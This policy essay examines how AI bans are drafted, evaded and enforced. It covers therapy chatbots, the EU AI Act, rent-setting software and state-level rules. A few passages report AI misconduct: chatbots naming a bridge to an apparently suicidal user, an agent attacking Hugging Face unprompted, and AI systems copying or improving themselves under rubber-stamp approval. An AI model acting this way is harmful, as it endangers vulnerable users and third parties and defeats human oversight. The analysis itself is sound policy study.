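The best evidence for therapy chatbots comes from a randomised trial published in 2025 by Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College. They gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders access to Therabot, a chatbot the team had trained on therapy dialogues, and put 104 others on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores among the depressed participants had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale, compared with 2.6 points for those on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

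A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who get any attention tend to improve more than people who get none. Trial staff also provided supervision that a phone app lacks. They monitored the conversations and stepped in more than two dozen times, about half of them to correct something Therabot had written. In a separate 2025 Stanford study without such supervision, some therapy chatbots named a tall bridge in New York after a user said he had lost his job and asked for tall bridges there. Neither result necessarily applies to current models, which may do better on both counts.

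Illinois therefore bans the kind of therapy chatbot with the strongest evidence. A Chicago clinic could not offer Therabot to its patients even if a licensed psychologist read every message, because the law forbids her to let AI communicate with them therapeutically. Those patients can still ask a general assistant the same questions at home, with nobody reviewing the replies. Slingshot AI made this complaint about its app, Ash. According to the Associated Press, the company showed people in Illinois who downloaded Ash a message in which it urged them to write to their legislators and argued that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The company has an obvious interest, but its description of the law's effect is largely right.

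The ban still stops companies from selling untested software as treatment to people who may delay seeing a doctor, and a regulator can enforce it by reading advertisements. The state does not appear to have announced any penalties under it. But as general assistants improve, fewer people will need a product labelled as therapy, and the ban will cover a smaller share of the chatbot use that helps or harms people.

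The case for banning virtual partners for minors is stronger, since the Therabot trial included only adults and tested treatment, not romance. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, before most of the state laws passed. A ban on all emotional support for teenagers would be harder to justify, because many already ask chatbots for advice and say it helps.

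Illinois could keep its ban on unlicensed therapy and add an exception for products that have passed a controlled trial and that a licensed professional supervises. The exception would have to specify which changes require a new trial, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight without changing the chatbot's name.

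## Competing advice on how to draft a lasting ban

A company may be able to escape the Illinois therapy ban by relabelling its chatbot. Scholars have advised lawmakers on this kind of problem for decades, mostly in relation to telephones, copyright and wiretaps. They disagree mainly about whether a law should name the technology it targets or describe only what that technology does.

### Describing effects

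A technology-neutral law refers to functions or effects. American copyright law, for example, defines a copy as an object that holds a work fixed "by any method now known or later developed", so the definition already covered songs stored on phones when such phones appeared.

Supporters of neutral drafting argue that technologies that do the same job should face the same rule, and that legislatures are too slow, and often too badly informed, to keep updating lists of devices. *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (Ohm, 2010) describes how American officials made this case against the 1978 law on foreign intelligence wiretaps. An agency could listen to a foreigner's calls abroad with almost no procedural hurdles if they travelled by satellite, but faced significant hurdles if they travelled by cable. Officials complained that telephone companies had since moved most international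 calls to fibre-optic cable, so the law now protected terrorists by accident. Congress dropped the distinction in 2007 and 2008.

Critics told Congress that cables already carried many international calls in 1978, so the distinction may have been deliberate. Ohm does not say which history is correct. He suspects lawmakers did not look harder because they believed neutrality was right in principle.

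In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) says he thinks laws on information and communication technology should avoid naming particular devices, but only as far as people can still tell what the law requires of them. How general the wording can be depends on the law's purpose, how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty. He suggests combining abstract rules with concrete ones and reviewing the mixture periodically.

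Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, questions whether neutrality achieves what legislators hope for, and notes that its advocates mean different things by it. Some want a law that lasts, some want the same rules online and offline, and some want to encourage people to adopt a technology. A rule can serve one of these aims and fail another.

### Naming the technology

Ohm recommends naming the technology more often, at least in laws on government surveillance. A law about telephones stops applying when people move to the internet, and he sees this "technology sunset" as an advantage. The government then has to return to Congress, which can debate the new technology using evidence about it.

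His main warning against neutral wording concerns a 1994 act that requires telecommunications carriers to make their networks easy to wiretap. Congress had worried almost entirely about digital telephone switches, but it wrote the duty in neutral terms. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband and internet telephone services, which Congress had hardly discussed. The neutral wording prevented a gap in the law, but it may also have let the commission extend the duty too far.

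Drafters can also be too specific. In 2000 Carnivore, an FBI tool for monitoring internet traffic, alarmed members of Congress. The next year Congress required agencies to report to a court when they used such a device on a "packet-switched data network", wording that also covers similar tools under other names. A year later it passed another reporting law that named the tool's model, DCS-1000, and its later versions. Ohm approves of the wording about networks but calls the model number a mistake.

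He can accept the sunset because other law remains in force. The Fourth Amendment still forbids unreasonable searches, and its vagueness makes government lawyers cautious. Telephone companies that fear lawsuits also hesitate to help with untried forms of surveillance. His argument is weaker for bans on companies, because there may be no comparable law to fall back on. Companies also have good reason to keep quiet when a ban no longer covers their products, whereas an intelligence agency that lacks a clear legal basis has a reason to ask Congress for a new law.

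Ohm also warns against making specificity a principle. Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* criticises neutral drafting more strongly, calling it "often self-defeating". Congress has based copyright law on technology-neutral rules for four decades but has still had to revise it repeatedly.

### Why wording is not enough

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorts the legal problems that new technology creates into four kinds:

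- Lawmakers may need a special law to ban, restrict or encourage the technology.
- People may not know how existing law applies to it.
- An existing rule may cover too much or too little.
- An existing rule may become obsolete.

A rule can become obsolete in several ways. People may stop doing what it regulates. For example, a 1992 American law on copying music onto digital tape lost most of its benefit to copyright owners when people stopped making such copies. The reason for the rule may also disappear. In 1927 Congress gave radio stations exclusive frequencies because there was no other way to prevent interference, but modern transmitters can share a frequency. Or the rule may become too expensive to enforce, as a ban on drugs in sport does when tests cannot detect the drugs.

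Bennett Moses uses car brakes to show the limits of careful wording. A law requiring anti-lock brakes in every new car would prohibit replacing them with another system that stops a car just as quickly. A maximum stopping distance on a wet road would treat all existing brakes fairly, but it would still exclude a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. Only a command as general as "All must act so as to preserve human life" would treat every future invention fairly, and it would have little effect on how anyone designs cars.

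She advises writing the rule around the most general goal that still works in practice and relying on institutions for the rest. An agency with technical staff can update the details faster than a legislature, judges can interpret a rule by its purpose, and law reform bodies can look for problems that the others miss.

Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, a textbook that draws on her later work, argues that lawmakers should first find out whether existing law can already deal with a new technology. He describes the call for new rules as a knee-jerk reaction, often encouraged by companies that want rules in their favour.

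### International red lines

A treaty often has no agency that can update its details, so more depends on its original wording. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth compared past attempts to ban or limit weapons and concluded that success depended on how horrible a weapon seemed relative to its military value, and on whether a ban was feasible, which includes having a clear line and a way to check compliance. They thought that a ban on all military AI was unrealistic but that limits on particular uses might work. Compliance is difficult to check with AI because two drones that look identical can run different software.

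In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers distinguish limits on how people use AI, such as letting it control nuclear weapons, from limits on what AI systems do, such as copying themselves without permission. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who supports such limits, has argued that a line should be precise enough for someone to detect a violation, and that crossing it should be obviously unacceptable.

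One proposal shows how hard it is to meet both tests. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. An inspector could look for unauthorised copies on other servers. But if an AI system writes 50 changes to its own training code and an engineer approves them all without reading them, the system has improved itself with explicit approval but almost no human control.

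### Looking for the way around

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) advise lawmakers to attack a draft as a hacker would attack a computer system. They apply this approach to the EU's AI Act, looking for what they call "avoision", evasion that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Compliance may cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, so companies have a reason to look for ways around the Act. Yew and colleagues sort these workarounds by what the company tries to avoid or exploit.

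The Act covers machine-based systems with some autonomy, so a company could try to avoid it by having a person nominally review each result and arguing that its software merely gives advice. Reviewers tend to rely too much on such advice, and if they approve nearly everything, the people affected are no safer. The company's argument looks weak because the Act's definition expressly includes systems that produce recommendations, but it might delay a case.

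A company may claim an exemption under the Act, for instance by presenting commercial development as scientific research. Yew and colleagues compare this to Japan's use of a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. The Act also exempts some open-source software, but not from its bans.

A company may also try to qualify for a category with lighter duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer could train a large model, use it to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold, and release only the smaller one, which may perform nearly as well as the large one.

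These examples are mostly hypothetical or come from other fields. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has documented such behaviour under the AI Act, and that courts may reject some of the arguments. Their list is therefore more useful as a checklist for drafters than as evidence of what companies do. They recommend stating plainly that adding a human reviewer does not take a system outside the Act, attaching conditions to the exemptions, and having independent experts rather than the companies assess risks.

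### Rent-setting software

American lawmakers have already redrafted one ban after a company found a way to keep operating under the earlier version. RealPage sells software that recommends to landlords the rent for each flat. The software drew on data from competing landlords, and the Justice Department sued, alleging that this helped them collude.

In 2024 San Francisco banned software that uses "non-public competitor data" to advise landlords on rents or on leaving flats empty. Philadelphia, Jersey City and Seattle also adopted bans on rent-setting software, according to Vinson & Elkins' *New York Enacts S7882 Prohibiting Algorithmic Coordination in Residential Rent-Setting*.

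Private data matter because advertised rents can mislead. A landlord might advertise a flat at $3,000 a month but give the tenant one month free, so the real rent averages $2,750 a month over a year. A rival who reads the advertisement sees only $3,000, but software with access to the lease can account for the discount.

RealPage changed its products so they could make recommendations from public data alone. In a November 2025 settlement with the Justice Department, it also agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to set rents. Competing landlords could still take advice from the same software.

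New York's legislature closed that route with a law that the governor signed in October 2025 and that took effect on 15 December. The text, New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 340-B*, does not distinguish between public and private data. It applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which has three parts:

- collecting prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords or managers
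- analysing that information by computer
- recommending rents, occupancy levels or other lease terms

Anyone who operates or licenses such software and thereby knowingly or recklessly helps landlords agree not to compete breaks the law. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on the software's recommendations also breaks the law. An earlier New York draft, reproduced by the bill database LegiPlex, defined a "pricing algorithm" and mentioned machine learning. The final text defines an algorithm so broadly that a spreadsheet formula would count, but the three-part function narrows the ban.

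HSF Kramer's *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) describes the law as a ban on using AI-driven programs to set rents, but it covers only software that performs all three functions in its definition. Morgan Lewis' *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement* (2025) notes that a tool that relies only on one landlord's own data is generally safe.

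| What the software does | Ban on non-public competitor data | New York's law |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends rents from several landlords' private lease records | Banned | Banned |
| Recommends rents from several landlords' advertised prices | Lawful | Banned |
| Recommends rents from one landlord's own records | Lawful | Lawful |
| Reports average advertised rents without recommending anything | Lawful | Lawful |

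RealPage could no longer comply by changing its data, so it sued in November 2025, arguing that New York was violating the First Amendment by banning advice based on public information, according to TechYes' *RealPage is suing to block New York's law*. That December, it asked the court to block the law in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The state's attorney general moved to dismiss the case in January 2026, arguing that pricing algorithms let landlords charge much more than a competitive market would allow (Multifamily Dive). RealPage opposed the motion in February, according to Law360's *RealPage, Inc. v. James*.

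The New York text may also overreach, because it covers anyone who owns even one rented flat. Suppose the owner of a single flat in Queens asks an AI assistant what rent to charge, and the assistant looks up a dozen other landlords' advertisements and suggests $2,900. Under a literal reading of the law, the assistant has collected, analysed and recommended. The owner might avoid liability because she did not know how the assistant worked, or because a court read the law in light of its title, which refers to agreements not to compete.

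The law may also leave a gap because it does not count landlords as separate if the same company manages their buildings. On a literal reading, a company that manages buildings for 30 competing owners could pool all their private data and recommend a rent for every flat.

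## How the three systems revise, enforce and repeal their bans

New York could close the loophole RealPage had used because a state legislature can pass a new law within months. Amending Article 5 ordinarily takes longer, because the European Commission has to propose the change and the European Parliament and the Council have to agree on the text. In China, the officials who enforce a ban can usually rewrite it themselves.

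### Changing the EU's list

The AI Act lists banned practices and high-risk uses, and the Commission has much more power over the high-risk list. It can add, change or remove uses by a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. A new use must fall within one of eight areas already in the Act, such as employment or policing, and must be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission could therefore impose new duties on a harmful kind of recruitment software without a new law, but could not ban the software.

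*Article 112* still requires the European Commission to check every year whether either list needs changing. The Commission must report its findings to the Parliament and the Council, but it doesn't have to propose anything. The first report was due in August 2025. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission told a member of the Parliament in March 2026 that it would finish in April. It published the report on 20 May.

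The Act sets out criteria for adding to the high-risk list but none for adding a ban, so the Commission inferred its own. It considers changing Article 5 only if a practice meets at least two tests:

- The practice is new or emerging, undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and falls outside the existing bans.
- Other EU legislation leaves a regulatory gap.

One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure or compromise databases. The European Commission replied that other EU laws, including a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, seemed to cover the risk well enough. It declined to propose a ban but said it would keep monitoring the issue.

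The proposed wording, which covered systems "intended" for malware, would probably have missed a general coding assistant that can write malware but was made for ordinary programming. It would also have missed an AI agent that attacks a computer system without instructions. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes such a case from the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

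### What the first review found

At a meeting in May 2025, most of the member states present saw no need to change the bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. The Commission received 547 responses to a public consultation that June and July, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society groups.

Just over a tenth of the respondents proposed new bans, such as on voice clones in consumer products and on AI-generated personas that deliver political messages. The Commission thought these did not meet the threshold for a ban. It counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied with the current list, although the consultation was mainly about the high-risk rules. The responses are therefore weak evidence that most people thought the bans were sufficient.

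The Commission also screened 3,791 incidents from a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covering January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. About a tenth involved products such as medical devices and self-driving cars. The Commission selected around 30 per cent (roughly 1,140) for closer study, and about two thirds of those related to Article 5.

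The Commission identified one potential gap in the bans from these incidents, sexual deepfakes, which lawmakers had already agreed to prohibit. But the database was poorly suited to finding others. Software compiles it, mostly from news reports, and the summaries were often too short to show whether a practice was already illegal. A company that secretly scores its workers' moods would be unlikely to appear in the database.

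The Commission said its evidence was thin because the rules for enforcing the bans would not apply until August 2026 and many countries had not yet appointed authorities. It said a more substantive evaluation would have to wait until the bans had applied for at least a year. The bans had applied for more than 15 months when the report came out, but the Commission had gathered its responses during the first six months, so the delay in publication did little to improve the evidence.

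The next review is due in 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published it yet. Article 112 also requires the Commission to report by August 2029 on how enforcement is organised and whether the EU needs a new enforcement agency.

### Who enforces Article 5

Member states had to appoint their enforcement authorities by 2 August 2025, and the Commission can start legal proceedings against any that did not, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). By 17 June, nine had appointed both required types of authority, 12 had taken some steps, and six had appointed none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

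Enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, but some countries have not yet appointed an authority to use them. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the new ban on sexual deepfakes. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that Belgium intends to give its telecoms regulator the central role, but its parliament must first pass a law and has not set a date for the vote. A country without an authority for the deepfake ban will probably have trouble enforcing the rest of Article 5 too.

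Denmark has moved faster. Its digital agency supervises the bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, face scraping and inferring emotions, while the data protection authority handles crime prediction and biometric categorisation, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. In September 2026 the digital agency announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, including in the telemarketing industry, where call centres may use software that reads workers' emotions (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)).

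No authority appears to have imposed a fine under Article 5 so far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states compared their experience with prohibited practices at a meeting on 18 November. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, but those questions do not concern the bans.

The European Commission's AI Office shares enforcement with the national authorities, and the Commission has opened an online complaint tool for the systems the office supervises. People can also ask a court to enforce the new bans directly, which could matter to a Belgian victim while her country has no regulator. Rules on how the office will impose fines were still in draft in October. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes a five-year limit on fining that would restart after any of six investigative steps, for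 up to ten years in total. A long investigation would be less likely to run out of time, but a company could remain under threat of a fine for a decade.

The ban on sexual deepfakes will be an early test of whether authorities can enforce the law. On 2 December, the day it began to apply, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online in the EU, according to research commissioned by Green members of the Parliament. The sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million from the EU. The only one that seemed to have gone offline was subject to Estonian law, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports. One day is too short to judge a ban, and authorities could not have fined anyone under it earlier. But the operators had known the date for months, and most evidently saw no need to shut down.

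### Interim rules and campaigns in China

In China, the CAC can issue binding rules without legislative approval. It drafts a rule with other ministries, publishes it for comment, usually for at least 30 days, and issues the final text once the agencies' leaders have approved it. Regulators can use the comments to correct mistakes before a rule takes effect. In 2023, for example, they dropped a draft requirement that chatbots' answers be "true and accurate".

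Many of these rules have "interim" in their titles, which means that regulators expect to revise them, not that they expire on a fixed date. The interim measures on generative AI have been in force since August 2023. Regulators have more often added new rules than revised existing ones. A company that launches a talking AI companion with a human face now has to check the deep synthesis provisions of 2022, the generative AI measures of 2023, the labelling measures of 2025 and the companion measures of 2026. If the draft rules on digital humans become final, it will have to check a fifth set.

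This way of making rules also limits the penalties. The State Council generally allows a ministry's own rules to set fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan for violations that harm people's life or health and in certain financial cases. These caps largely explain the low fines in the rules on algorithms and companions. Regulators can impose much larger fines when a national statute also applies, as they did against Trip.com under the anti-monopoly law. Otherwise they rely on orders to suspend a service, removal from app stores and periodic campaigns.

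A campaign checklist can give a vague ban a definite meaning in weeks, as the 2024 checklist did for prices, but the next checklist can change that meaning.

Companies and users in China have little chance to challenge the rules themselves. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a company can ask a court to overturn a fine but not to annul the ministry's rule. A court can refuse to rely on a rule that conflicts with a higher law, and the State Council can cancel a rule it considers inappropriate, but neither power gives companies or users a general right of appeal. A lawsuit like Christopher Kohls's, which ended most of California's ban on election deepfakes, could not be brought in China.

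That probably makes companies more cautious than the text requires, as when ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew custom companions from adults too. An American company might have asked a judge what the rule meant before removing the feature.

### Sessions and attorneys general in US states

Most American state legislatures meet every year, often for only a few months, so a bill that misses the deadline usually has to wait until the next year. Texas holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so its legislators ordinarily could not change the 2025 AI act during 2026, even if they found a loophole the day it took effect. A governor can call a special session, but usually does so only for urgent business.

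State attorneys general often enforce the resulting laws. Their offices already have investigators and lawyers, so a state does not have to create a new regulator before a ban can work, whereas many EU countries did. But the same staff also enforce consumer, antitrust and many other laws, and may prefer older statutes they know how to use. If the attorney general does not bring a case, victims have no remedy under the act unless it also lets them sue, as California's companion chatbot law does.

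Colorado shows how easily a state can undo an AI law before it applies. In May 2024 it adopted a broad act on AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or a home. The act required the companies that make or use these systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, but it did not ban the systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it but publicly asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

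Colorado's lawmakers failed to agree on a revision of the state's AI act in their regular 2025 session, so in a special session that August they postponed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a version that drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirement to assess a system's impact. Instead, companies must tell people when an AI system is used in decisions about them, explain decisions that go against them, and let them correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The original act was replaced before it took effect, and the new one takes effect on 1 January 2027, so an applicant whom an AI system rejected unfairly in 2026 could not rely on either version.

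The EU also postponed its high-risk duties in 2026, but left all eight existing bans in place and added two. Broad duties impose costs on every company that uses AI for hiring or lending, whereas a ban on social scoring costs most companies nothing. Bans therefore usually have fewer opponents, but some of those opponents are powerful. Virginia, for example, reversed its near-ban on police facial recognition after a year.

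### Whether Congress will override the states

Congress has tried to stop states from regulating AI but does not appear to have passed a general law that does so. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it.

President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. The order also put some states' federal broadband money at risk. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so the order cannot repeal one by itself.

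The order also asked Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, but told them to spare those on child safety and on how state governments buy and use AI. Such a law could leave in place New York's chatbot ban for minors and most limits on police facial recognition, but threaten the Illinois ban on AI therapy for adults. City bans on police facial recognition also have some constitutional protection. Congress can override state rules for private companies, but it generally cannot order a city's police to use a particular technology. It can, however, offer money to cities that do.

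Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and voter surveys suggested that concerns about AI and data centres contributed, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The result probably makes Congress less likely to pass a law that only blocks state rules. A federal law with its own strong protections might attract more votes and still replace state bans that go further. Until Congress passes such a law, companies will have to keep challenging state laws one at a time under the First Amendment or existing federal statutes.

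### From a new harm to a binding ban

Each system's response time depends partly on the starting point chosen. The table measures from the event that made a problem prominent to the date when the first relevant rules took effect or will take effect.

| System | Event | Rules in force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | 15 August 2023, mostly duties | Over 8 months |
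| California, election deepfakes | Fake Biden robocalls, January 2024 | September 2024; a judge blocked the main ban in October | 8 months |
| EU, sexual deepfakes | Grok's edited pictures, December 2025 | 2 December 2026 | 11 months |
| California, companion chatbots | Lawsuit over a Florida teenager's suicide, October 2024 | 1 January 2026, mostly duties | 14 months |
| China, companion chatbots | The same lawsuit | 15 July 2026 | 21 months |
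| New York, unsafe chatbot features for minors | The same lawsuit | 1 January 2027 | 26 months |

China can act fastest in principle, but it took longer than California to regulate AI companions. Its regulators followed the American cases from abroad, so the lawsuit may be a less suitable starting point for them. Their eventual measures were stricter than California's.

The EU's 11 months are exceptional, because lawmakers could add the ban to a bill that already had a deadline. The original list first applied three years and nine months after the Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the enforcement rules applied 18 months after that. If a new harmful practice appears in 2027 and no suitable bill is under way, a ban is likely to take closer to the time the original list took.

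California passed its first law quickly, but a judge blocked the main ban within weeks. A slower draft might have done better if legislators had used the time to narrow it. Waiting is also risky, as the fake Biden calls showed, because the next election may come before the law is in place.
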